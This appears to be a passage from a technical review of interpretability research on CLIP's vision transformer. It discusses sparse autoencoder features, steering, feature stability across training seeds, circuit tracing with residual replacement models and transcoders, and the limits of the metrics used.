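Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained a dictionary of 49,152 features on all the tokens output by layer 11 of ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers. Some features responded to hens, yellow things, nets or the word "MILK" in a picture. Many features that fired rarely and weakly, for images of many classes, had no apparent meaning.

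To find out whether CLIP uses these features, Lim and colleagues replaced the tokens of layer 11 with their reconstructions and ran the last layer on them. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the reconstructions left out some information that the model uses to classify images. With every feature switched off, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Switching off the features most often active for a class lowered accuracy sharply. Switching off random features, again a weak control, had little effect until a large number were off. Switching off the features most often active across the whole data set also had little effect at first.

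The study's main question was what changes when someone adapts CLIP to a new task. MaPLe, the method it examines, adds trained tokens to the first few layers of both the image and the text encoder and leaves CLIP's weights alone. Lim and colleagues could therefore use the same dictionary before and after. They counted how many of the most active features per class stayed the same:

| Data set | Accuracy, CLIP → MaPLe | Active in both | Newly active | No longer active |
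|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% → 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% → 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 |

For the flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with almost no change in the features. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly links existing features to the right classes, except on EuroSAT. In circuit terms, it mostly changes the edges from existing nodes to the output.

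This conclusion is partly a result of using a shared dictionary. The dictionary's directions come from unadapted CLIP, so a new direction in MaPLe would appear as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error, rather than as a new feature. The researchers repeated the switching-off experiments on MaPLe and the dictionary still worked, which makes the problem less serious. MaPLe also changes the text encoder, so some of the new links may lie in the class vectors rather than in the image encoder.

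### Steering with a feature

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how individual features can change the encoder's output. They set one feature of ViT-B/32 to a fixed high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. The score is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten words.

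In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) scored above 0.1. A "dragon" feature moved all the probability to a single word, while an "apache" feature spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aviation" and "rescue". A feature that promoted several unrelated words would score just as high. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a feature with little effect may be useless, work only together with others, or represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

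Steering the sparse features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering the encoder's own neurons (the coordinates of its residual stream) reached about 50. The researchers sampled a quarter of each, about 12,000 features but only 192 of the 768 coordinates. That is one word for every 22 features, compared with one for every four coordinates. The features' advantage therefore comes from the size of the dictionary, and a single feature is no easier to steer than a single coordinate.

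Circuits are hard to draw when so many features are active at once. In the autoencoders with a ReLU, between 300 and 700 features were active on each patch. ViT-B/32 has 49 patches, so one picture can involve 15,000 to 34,000 active features, counting each patch separately. Joseph and colleagues contrast the count per patch with the 20 to 50 typical of the language model GPT-2, and suspect a fundamental difference between images and text. Part of the difference may come from the training settings, since Ro and colleagues fixed the number of active features at 30 per patch and still explained about 90% of the variance in ViT-B/16.

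Switching features off gives more realistic evidence than raising them to extreme values. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP's guesses about gender depend partly on hair colour. When Joseph and colleagues removed the features for blond hair in layer 7 or 8, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing the original neurons in those layers changed nothing. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against misleading backgrounds, removing features raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6% at best, in layer 2, and made no difference in the last layer. In these tests, the features were also chosen to keep overall accuracy high. When the researchers let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%, the worst group reached 36.6% on Waterbirds, in layer 5, and 86.7% on CelebA, in layer 9. They suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easier to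 isolate in early layers, before later layers mix them with other things.

### Local and global features

A feature that people label "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole animal. Ro and colleagues call this difference the feature's information scope. To measure it, they take the five images that activate a feature most and cut two crops from each, shifted against each other by one patch. The overlapping patches contain exactly the same pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ. The researchers compare where the feature fires in the two crops:

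$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big).$$

CDS stands for Contextual Dependency Score. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the feature's activation maps over the overlap, each rescaled to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap.

In ViT-B/16 the overlap is 13 patches wide, so $D$ is about 18.4. A feature that stays on the dog's nose in both crops has a score of 0. If its activation moves five patches to the side, the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. Ro and colleagues set the boundary for this model at 0.14, where there is a gap in the distribution, and found 17,329 local features and 7,247 global ones. In ViT-L/14 they found 27,887 local features and 4,881 global ones.

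The global features fire mainly on background tokens with very large norms, like those that Jiang and colleagues traced to a few units. In ViT-B/16, the features had an average activation of 83.5 on these tokens and 1.7 on all others. Earlier work had linked these tokens to information about the whole image, and their positions jump when the crop shifts. The score measures this movement, which doesn't always show whether a feature concerns the whole image. For example, a feature for beach scenes that fired evenly on every patch would have identical maps in both crops, so it would count as local even though it concerned the whole image.

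Ro and colleagues then removed each group from the tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left, for classification on ImageNet and for outlining objects on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes:

| Encoder | Task | All features | Global removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ADE20K overlap | 25.9% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
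| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet accuracy | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | ADE20K overlap | 26.7% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ImageNet accuracy | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ADE20K overlap | 24.9% | 24.0% | 15.5% |

The local features are clearly necessary for outlining objects. It is less clear which features classification needs, because removing either group improved it in the last model. A probe trained after the removal shows what information is still available, and it can use that information in place of what was removed.

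These features also can't be nodes in a circuit for CLIP's own answers. CLIP takes its image vector from the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect that vector. A patch feature can affect it only if the feature exists at least one layer earlier, where an attention head can still move it to the class token. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) avoids this problem by adjusting learned features of the class token itself, and reports that doing so in the last block of ViT-L/14 raised accuracy on three data sets.

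### Mixed units and binding failures

CLIP often recognises the properties in a picture without attaching them to the right objects, a problem called binding failure. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) showed ViT-L/14 a picture with a red square and a green circle. For the text "a green square", a saliency map highlighted both objects. They suspected that the cause was units that respond to several properties at once.

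They made 500 pictures to look for such units, using five simple shapes, six colours and five positions. They recorded the 1,024 outputs of the MLP in each layer and looked at the 30 pictures that activated each output most. Output 563 in layer 16 responded to squares and circles, and to pink. These outputs are coordinates of what the MLP adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the MLP, and there is little reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning.

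They then compared pairs of properties. Pairs with more superposition, by their measure, had image vectors that were closer together and easier to confuse. They describe this correlation as weak and leave open whether it is causal.

A bigger problem is that the measure can't distinguish outputs that each respond to one property from outputs that respond to both. For each output, it adds the shares of the two properties among the top pictures and divides by the sum of the shares of all 16 properties, which is always 1. If one output responds only to red and another only to squares, the total for "red" and "square" across the two outputs is 1 + 1 = 2. If both outputs respond half to red and half to squares, the total is again 2. The correlation may therefore only reflect how common each property is among the selected outputs.

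Separating mixed units into clean features might not fix binding failures either. Suppose an encoder has perfect features for red, green, square and circle. A red square beside a green circle activates all four, and so does a green square beside a red circle. The activations on each patch distinguish the two pictures, since "red" and "square" fire in the same place only in the first. Lim and colleagues summarise an image by counting the patches on which each feature fires, which discards that information. A circuit for "a green square" would have to use position information or include a feature for the combination.

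### Where a feature fires and what causes it

People usually label a feature by looking at the patches where it fires. By the late layers, attention has mixed information across the picture, so the cause may be in a different patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in an open reproduction of CLIP's ViT-L/14, with a sparse autoencoder for every layer. One feature, which they call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor. They traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when a frowning face was also present.

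Their method starts from the feature's activation and passes relevance scores backward through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. They call the resulting map the effective receptive field. They checked it with an insertion test, which adds the original patches to a blank image in order of importance and measures how quickly the feature's activation returns. Adding a patch that merely displays the activation should restore little of it.

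When patches were added to a blank image, those ranked by the traced evidence restored the activation much faster than those ranked by where the feature fired. The advantage held across the layers but was modest for features that fire on the objects they represent. Layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention did better than plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. A blank image with a few patches is an unusual input, so the test may be inaccurate for features that need a whole scene, but it compares both rankings under the same conditions.

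Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Displaced features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14% (95% interval roughly 9% to 22%). The first 100 features may not be typical, because the study used a Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the earliest features have to reconstruct the token without the later ones and tend to be the most general.

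This fits well with the global features reported by Ro and colleagues, whose activation can jump across the image when the crop moves by one patch. The location of such a feature seems to reflect where the encoder stores information more than where in the image that information came from. Most late features fire on the thing they represent, but a researcher can't tell which ones do from the activation map alone.

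### Dictionaries from different seeds

Training with a different random seed gives a different dictionary. If a feature appears in only one dictionary, a circuit built on it may describe that training run more than the encoder. Li tested this on SigLIP and on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, but not on OpenAI's CLIP.

Li trained five sparse autoencoders for each setting and sampled 128 features from each. Every sampled feature got a partner in each of the other four dictionaries, chosen so that the directions of all the pairs agreed as closely as possible. Li then ablated the feature, separately ablated its partner, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the encoder's output over 500 photographs:

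$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner whose ablation has exactly the same effect at half the size just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Dictionary size | Active per token | Pairs that pass (of 2,560) | Features that pass with all four partners (of 640) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
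| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No pair passed when the partner came from an autoencoder with random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. The passing pairs therefore reflect something in the encoder that separate training runs both learned.

A similar direction was not enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs agreed well in both their decoder directions and their encoder rows, and 208 of them still failed. Two features can write the same direction on different patches. Li shows that the difference between what two features add to the layer is

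$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

measured relative to the size of the first feature's contribution. Here $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of their activations across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c=0.98$ and $r=1$, the difference is 0.14 if $\rho$ is 0.95, but 1.02 if $\rho$ is 0.5. The quantity needs no run through the later layers, and a threshold of 0.25 on it predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

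Few of the failures occur because the second dictionary splits a feature into several. Li tested for this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary. This produced a good match for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly agreeing pairs in each setting.

The low shares may be partly due to the small training sets, since each autoencoder saw only 4,000 images. Larger dictionaries also seem to lower the share. In the run that Li used to develop the test, 41% of pairs passed for a dictionary of 6,144 features at layer 11 of DINOv2, compared with 70% for the dictionary half that size. The dictionaries for CLIP are larger still, with 24,576 to 49,152 features, but researchers have also trained them on far more images. Someone would have to repeat the test on CLIP to find out which effect is stronger.

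### When a feature can serve as a node

The "MILK" feature of Lim and colleagues is a candidate for a node in the circuit for "milk can". A node needs both incoming and outgoing edges. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of an encoder row, which determines when the feature fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds. Incoming edges therefore depend on the encoder row, and outgoing edges on the decoder direction. Li made copies of each autoencoder that kept every decoder direction but exchanged the encoder rows, and none of the 640 pairs tested in these copies passed, so a direction alone is not a usable node.

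The label should come from what activates the feature. Inserting only the patches with the letters into a blank image should activate it, and inserting the rest of the carton should not. If the rest of the carton also activates it, the feature may represent milk more generally.

To be part of a circuit, a feature also needs a route to the output and an effect along that route. The "MILK" feature is in layer 11, so the heads of layer 12 can carry it to the class token. Whether they do depends on the picture. The test is to remove the feature while the model processes ordinary photographs containing the word, and see whether the score for "milk can" falls. Steering raises the feature to an extreme value, so it shows only what the feature could do.

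A claim about CLIP itself also requires a second dictionary to contain a feature whose removal has nearly the same effect. A feature that fails this test may still be real, because removing it changes the encoder's output. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds may divide the same activations differently, in which case the circuit diagram depends partly on the seed.

The circuit also has to include the reconstruction error as a separate node. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, leaving it out lowers accuracy by more than three points, and the error may contain a concept that is missing from the dictionary. None of these conditions requires people to be able to name the feature. Researchers score that separately. A sparse autoencoder also doesn't show how an MLP computed the feature from earlier ones, so some researchers use transcoders for that.

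## Feature circuits traced from the first layer to the last

Sparse autoencoders identify a circuit's nodes, but not the edges between them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained autoencoders throughout CLIP's ViT-B/16, DINOv2, and a ViT-B/16 supervised with ImageNet labels, then measured how strongly the features of neighbouring layers are connected. Given a photograph and a class, their method produces a graph that leads from colours and textures in the early layers to whole objects in the late ones.

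### The residual replacement model

A replacement model is a copy of a network in which researchers have replaced some of the computations with sparse features so that they can read circuits from it. Kim and colleagues replace the contents of the residual stream at each layer with a list of active features plus an error term, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The features and error terms are the nodes of the circuit. An edge runs from a node in one layer to a node in the next and covers every path between them, whether through an attention head, through the MLP or straight along the stream.

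The circuits' layers are numbered 0 to 10, but a ViT-B/16 has twelve layers, so the circuits seem to have no nodes for the last layer's output. This matters little in CLIP, because the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the image vector.

This model splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches and adds a class token, for a total of 197 tokens. If every feature had a separate node on every token, a single pair of features would have 197 × 197 = 38,809 possible edges. Kim and colleagues therefore average each feature's activation over all tokens, which leaves one node per feature. They argue that many tokens carry similar features, so the interactions between tokens add little information. Because they need only the total over tokens, they can compute the edges about 200 times faster, in a few seconds per image.

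The importance of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u').$$

Here $m$ is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the data set. Suppose a keypad feature has an activation of 5 on a photograph of a telephone and a median of 1. Raising it by 1 would raise a button feature in the next layer by 0.5, and raising the button feature by 1 would raise $m$ by 0.2. The importance of the edge is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. This estimates how much of the telephone's score depends on the keypad feature being unusually active, counting only its influence through the button feature. (In practice, the method computes such products for pairs of tokens and adds them up.)

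CLIP has no built-in list of classes, and Kim and colleagues don't specify how they obtained its class scores. The circuits end in CLIP's own zero-shot classifier if the scores came from text vectors, or in an added classifier that CLIP itself doesn't use if one was trained on top.

### Selecting the nodes backward

The search starts at the last layer of the graph and keeps the $k$ nodes that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it adds up each node's edges to the nodes already selected and keeps the $k$ nodes with the largest sums. It repeats this until it reaches the first layer. Kim and colleagues use $k = 3$ for the circuits they interpret in their main text, so each circuit has at most 33 nodes.

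Earlier work on language models had ranked a node by its edges to all the nodes of the next layer. To see the difference, suppose that the button feature is the only selected node in layer 7 and that layer 6 offers two candidates:

| Candidate in layer 6 | Edge to the button feature | Edges to all other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wood grain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

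The new rule selects the keypad, which better explains the button feature, whereas the older rule would select the wood grain, perhaps because the telephone lies on a desk and other features depend on the desk. The new rule produces a circuit that is easier to follow but may omit a path that contributes more to the class score.

This rule also differs from the cross-layer attribution of Rajaram and colleagues, which is designed to find strong connections between successive layers whether or not they affect a class. Edge importance here includes the factor $\partial m/\partial d$, so a strong connection has zero importance if the class score doesn't depend on the later feature.

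### Correcting the gradients

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to attention and normalisation. They adapted LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales some backward gradient paths to make the features' contributions add up to the output, apart from a remainder due to the network's bias terms.

Multiplying gradients by inputs to measure contributions needs a correction when the network normalises a vector. Suppose a step divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and passes on the first number, 0.6. The gradient of that output is 0.128 for the first input and −0.096 for the second. Multiplied by the inputs, these give contributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero, not 0.6. Treating the length as a constant changes the gradients to 0.2 and 0, and the contributions to 0.6 and 0. Kim and colleagues apply this correction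 to the normalisation inside the autoencoder by blocking the gradient through the standard deviation.

The corrected numbers are better for dividing up an existing score, but they no longer describe what a small change to the network would do. For example, raising the second input would still lower the output, because it lengthens the vector. The edges in the graph are therefore estimates, and ablations are needed to test whether the selected nodes matter.

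### Faithfulness, completeness and causality

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Their ablations replace a feature's activation with its median. With $G$ for the full graph, $C$ for the circuit and $\emptyset$ for an empty circuit, faithfulness is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}.$$

If the full model gives the class a score of 12, the empty circuit gives 2 and the circuit gives 10, faithfulness is (10 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 80%. Faithfulness is a stricter measure than the accuracy that Żukowska and colleagues used, since a circuit can lose half of its score and still rank the right class first.

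Completeness measures how much the model depends on the circuit. It applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, $f(G\setminus C)$. If removing the circuit lowers the score from 12 to 3, the rest of the model retains 10% of the score under this formula. Lower values are better, so the results give 1 minus this value, here 90%.

To measure causality, the researchers ablate the circuit's nodes in one layer and average the fractions by which the activations of its nodes in later layers fall. If one later node drops from 4 to 1 and another from 2 to 1.5, the falls are 75% and 25%, so causality is 50%.

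For CLIP, the results were as follows:

| Nodes and method | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 27.0% | 84.4% | 31.1% |
| Features, older rule, plain gradient | 50.7% | 99.3% | 40.3% |
| Features, new rule, plain gradient | 52.2% | 99.2% | 43.0% |
| Features, new rule, corrected gradient | 82.3% | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| Features, cross-layer attribution | 36.7% | 93.5% | 55.1% |
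| Neurons, new rule, corrected gradient | 32.4% | 95.4% | Not measured |

The corrected gradient added 30 points to CLIP's faithfulness, almost all of the improvement. The new selection rule, which changes how the search uses edges, added only 1.5 points, compared with 9.3 in the supervised model.

Feature circuits are also far more faithful than neuron circuits (82.3% versus 32.4%). However, the "neurons" here seem to be the original coordinates of the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't show how faithful circuits of MLP units would be.

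CLIP is the hardest of the three models to reproduce with a small circuit, at least by this measure:

| Model | Faithfulness, features | Faithfulness, neurons | Causality, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1% | 61.4% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 53.8% |

CLIP may spread the evidence for an ImageNet class over more features because it never learned to separate those classes. The gradient estimates may also be worse for CLIP.

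The faithfulness and completeness tests switch nodes on and off, so two circuits with the same nodes but completely different edges would get the same scores. The causality test comes closer to testing edges, but it removes all of a layer's circuit nodes at once, so it can't confirm an individual edge. Cross-layer attribution did slightly better than the new method on causality. Kim and colleagues think this is because cross-layer attribution looks specifically for nodes that affect the next layer. They had to reimplement it from the published description because no code was available.

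### What an average over circuit sizes means

The 82.3% is the area under a curve, not the score of a circuit with three features per layer. Kim and colleagues measured each circuit at eleven sizes to get the curve: no features, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the largest layer's features, and all features.

They say only that they aggregate over these sizes, but the numbers fit an area measured on a linear scale. Circuits with at least half of the features take up half of the range on such a scale. A circuit that reproduces nothing until it contains half of the features, then climbs in a straight line to 100%, would score 25%. Random neuron circuits scored 24.9%, 24.7% and 25.0% in the three models.

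If this reading is right, small circuits have very little influence on the area under the curve. A curve that stayed at zero up to 10% of the features and then rose steadily to 100% at 20% would have an area of 85%, more than CLIP's 82.3%. The real curves probably rise much earlier, but the area doesn't show how much of the score a circuit reproduces when it is small enough for a person to read. Reporting a separate value for three features per layer would show this.

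The same arithmetic makes the completeness result more impressive. If the score falls steadily, an area of 99.7% means that removing about 1% of the features in each layer erases more than three quarters of the class score. So CLIP depends heavily on the selected features. It may depend on them for other classes too, because $m$ also drops to zero if an ablation leaves the encoder unable to tell any classes apart. Rajaram and colleagues guarded against this by measuring accuracy on classes that did not contain the concept.

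Before computing the area, Kim and colleagues also limited every value to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose again that the full model scores 12 and the empty circuit 2. A circuit that scores 15 has a faithfulness of 130%, which is capped at 100%, the same as a perfect match. They cap such values because they want circuits that match the model's behaviour, but the cap doesn't penalise overshooting. A circuit can easily overshoot by leaving out features that lower the class score, and those features may help CLIP avoid confusing similar objects.

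### Three objects in CLIP

The examples for CLIP include circuits for a cellular telephone, a wall clock and an oscilloscope. Kim and colleagues interpret the main features of these circuits as follows, where L7#518 means feature 518 in layer 7.

| Layers | Cellular telephone | Wall clock | Oscilloscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Uniform blue | Background | Background |
| 6 | Keypad | Numbers | None named |
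| 7 | Device with buttons (L7#518) | Tick marks | Buttons (L7#518) |
| 8 | Device that displays the time | Round clock | Display; body |
| 9 | Communication device | Clock | Red line |
| 10 | Communication device | Clock | Wire; oscilloscope |

The telephone circuit starts with the blue colour of this particular phone. The keypad comes next, followed by broader labels: a device with buttons, a device that displays the time, and a device for communication. In the wall clock circuit, the numbers come before the tick marks, and the round clock comes after both. The oscilloscope circuit has several separate parts in layer 8, and the red line attached to the instrument in layer 9 becomes a wire in layer 10.

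L7#518 appears in both the telephone and the oscilloscope circuits. Both graphs use the same dictionary, so this is the same direction in the residual stream. This suggests that CLIP detects buttons once and uses the result for different objects. Other features, such as the time display for the telephone or the screen and the wire for the oscilloscope, must then separate the two classes. One could test this by removing L7#518 on photographs of both objects and checking whether both scores fall, along with the activations of the features it supposedly feeds.

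The wall clock and oscilloscope circuits also share a background feature, L1#236. It may appear in the wall clock circuit because a plain wall is evidence for a wall clock, or because a node's importance is summed over tokens. A feature with a tiny effect on each of 150 background patches can outrank one with a larger effect on the five patches that show the hands. The graph doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it combines the patches.

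These labels are interpretations based on one photograph per object. Their order makes a convincing story, but a different reader might have called the "device that displays the time" a "small digital screen". The edges alone don't show that CLIP goes from one idea to a more general one.

### Where a circuit combines features and where it copies them

A separate analysis of the supervised model helps show how much computation such a graph contains. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with features for green colours, adds features for round shapes in layer 6 and round fruits in layer 8, and reaches a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Kim and colleagues compared the decoder directions of features in neighbouring layers. The closest match to a feature was always in the circuit's next layer, and in all but three pairs of layers, the strongest edge led to the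 closest match.

Many of the strong edges therefore seem to show the residual stream carrying the same feature forward. For example, an arrow from "clock" in layer 9 to "clock" in layer 10 may involve no new recognition. This resembles RN50's last block, where most channels appeared to get nearly all of their activation from the shortcut.

One of the exceptions looks like a real combination. Two features in layer 3 had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their combined vector had a similarity of 0.62. But the closest single feature in layer 3 reached 0.68, so the evidence for a combination also depends on the two edges being similarly strong.

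The other two exceptions are the steps from layer 0 to 1 and from layer 8 to 9, where the error term seems to play a significant part. The Granny Smith feature first appears in the step from layer 8 to 9. The main text explains this feature as a combination of colour and shape, which is plausible, but it also comes partly from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Researchers can also trace an internal feature by setting $m$ to its activation instead of a class score. In CLIP, features for lines at different angles combine into a curve detector in layer 3, much as in the early layers of InceptionV1. Another circuit combines a feature for the bottom of the image with one for objects to produce a feature for the background at the bottom. These circuits are easier to test than the one for telephones, because a researcher can draw a line at any angle or move an object up and down.

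### 6,600 features labelled by hand

The names in the circuits come from Kim and colleagues, who labelled 200 features in each of eleven layers in each of the three models, 6,600 in total, and cross-checked the labels. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects and their parts became more common later. CLIP and DINOv2 followed roughly the same pattern as the supervised model.

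Many early features had looked meaningless because researchers usually displayed only the top images for each feature, and an early feature may fire on just one patch of an image. Kim and colleagues therefore also showed the top patches. One early feature of the supervised model detects L-shaped corners, but it doesn't respond when the patch grid cuts the corner in two.

Raters who didn't know whether they were seeing a feature or a neuron judged each one as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no experience in this kind of research did the same. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

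This is good evidence that people can find a pattern in many of the features, but it is harder to say whether they find the right one. For the late layers, raters also saw class labels and an estimate of which classes the feature promotes. These help a rater name a feature, but they also make a rater more likely to name a feature in a clock circuit "clock". The autoencoders were trained only on ImageNet photographs, so features for politicians or emotions would probably not have appeared.

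### Images of one class converge

To test whether a circuit applies to more than one photograph, Kim and colleagues compared circuits with 100 features per layer for pairs of images. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared nodes divided by the total number of nodes in both circuits, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. If two sets of 100 features share 40, the Dice score is 0.40. Random sets drawn from 3,000 features would score about 0.03, so the adjusted score is 0.37.

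In all three models, two images of the same class shared more features in later layers than in earlier ones, while images of different classes still shared few. This makes sense if a red telephone and a blue one activate different colour features early on and the same telephone feature later. The pattern suggests that the late part of a circuit describes a class better than the early part, which may describe the individual photograph.

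The search method probably contributes to this convergence. For two images of the same class, the search starts from the same class score, whose gradient near the output is likely to be similar for both images. The search will then favour the same late features whenever they are active. For images of different classes, it starts from different scores. Comparing all the strongly active features in each layer, without using a class score to select them, would show how much of the convergence comes from the encoder.

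### Graffiti on freight cars

The best test of a single named feature was run on the supervised model, so it isn't evidence about CLIP. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and a model can learn to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. In the circuit for one such photograph, the freight car feature in layer 10 received input from features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9. To test the graffiti feature, Kim and colleagues removed it from the model.

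They did the same for six more classes that earlier work had linked to misleading cues, including bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. In each case they inspected the circuit of one photograph and picked one feature to remove. Then they measured how well the class score separates pictures that contain the real object from pictures that contain only the cue. The measure is the probability that a random picture of the first kind scores higher than a random picture of the second kind:

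| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Object scores above cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| One feature removed per class | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| SpuFix, which uses the whole training set | 84.8% | 91.7% |

Removing one feature produced about four fifths of the improvement achieved by SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class. The features were found in single photographs, but the effect of removing them carried over to other photographs, so they evidently represent something the model uses. The researchers knew beforehand which classes had a problem and chose the features by hand. Removing the container or wheel feature for comparison would show whether the improvement is specific to the graffiti feature or would result from removing any strong input.

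The experiment removes the graffiti node, which also cuts any connections from it that bypass the freight car feature. It therefore tests the node as a whole but not its specific connection to the freight car feature.

The result may not transfer to CLIP, because the supervised model was trained only on the label "freight car" for a picture that also contained graffiti. A caption might mention the graffiti, which could lead CLIP to represent it separately. The same experiment would be easy to run on CLIP, since the autoencoders already exist.

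### What the graph leaves out

An edge in the residual replacement model shows that one feature affects another, but not how. The effect of the red line on the wire feature could come from the MLP, from a head that collects information from other patches, or from the residual stream. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures attention and the MLPs only indirectly, through the gradients. Żukowska and colleagues similarly object that node-based circuits in general identify the information in a network but not the route it takes.

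The route matters especially in CLIP's last four layers, where Gandelsman and colleagues found that attention writes most of what distinguishes the classes into the class token. In the averaged graph, the class token shares a node with the other 196 tokens. A clock feature looks the same on the patches as on the class token, so the graph doesn't show when the information reaches the token that CLIP uses. Kim and colleagues mention the class token's interactions as worth studying separately.

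Averaging also removes spatial relations. A telephone with a screen above its keypad gives the same averages as a picture with a screen in one corner and a keypad in another, if the features fire equally strongly in both. Position features restore some of this information, but the graph can't show that "keypad" and "bottom" were active on the same patch. If CLIP uses the arrangement of the parts to recognise a telephone, the graph would not show it.

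*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders don't cleanly reveal how features cause one another. It instead replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what the MLP does to its input, so each feature belongs to a particular step of the computation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders in CLIP itself to trace how the encoder recognises abstract concepts.

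## Transcoder circuits and the recognition of abstract concepts

A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than the contents of a layer. In 2026, researchers used transcoders in CLIP to find out how much each layer contributes to later ones and how the encoder recognises abstract concepts such as "angry".

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

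Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced the method for language models. For an MLP with input $x$, a transcoder computes

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\phi$ sets all but a few of the features in $z$ to zero. Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2$. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but its target is its own input.

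Suppose an MLP receives a token that contains "flames" and "frown" and adds "anger" to it. An autoencoder trained on the MLP's output may find an "anger" feature, but its encoder row detects anger that is already there. In a transcoder, the feature's encoder row would respond to flames and frowns, and its decoder direction would add anger, so a researcher can see both what activates the feature and what it adds.

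Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's feature typically combines a great many MLP units, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing the feature through all of them produces a circuit that is unmanageably large or that mixes up what happens on a single input with what happens in general. By contrast, the connection between two transcoder features is mostly an inner product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads, and this product is the same for every image.

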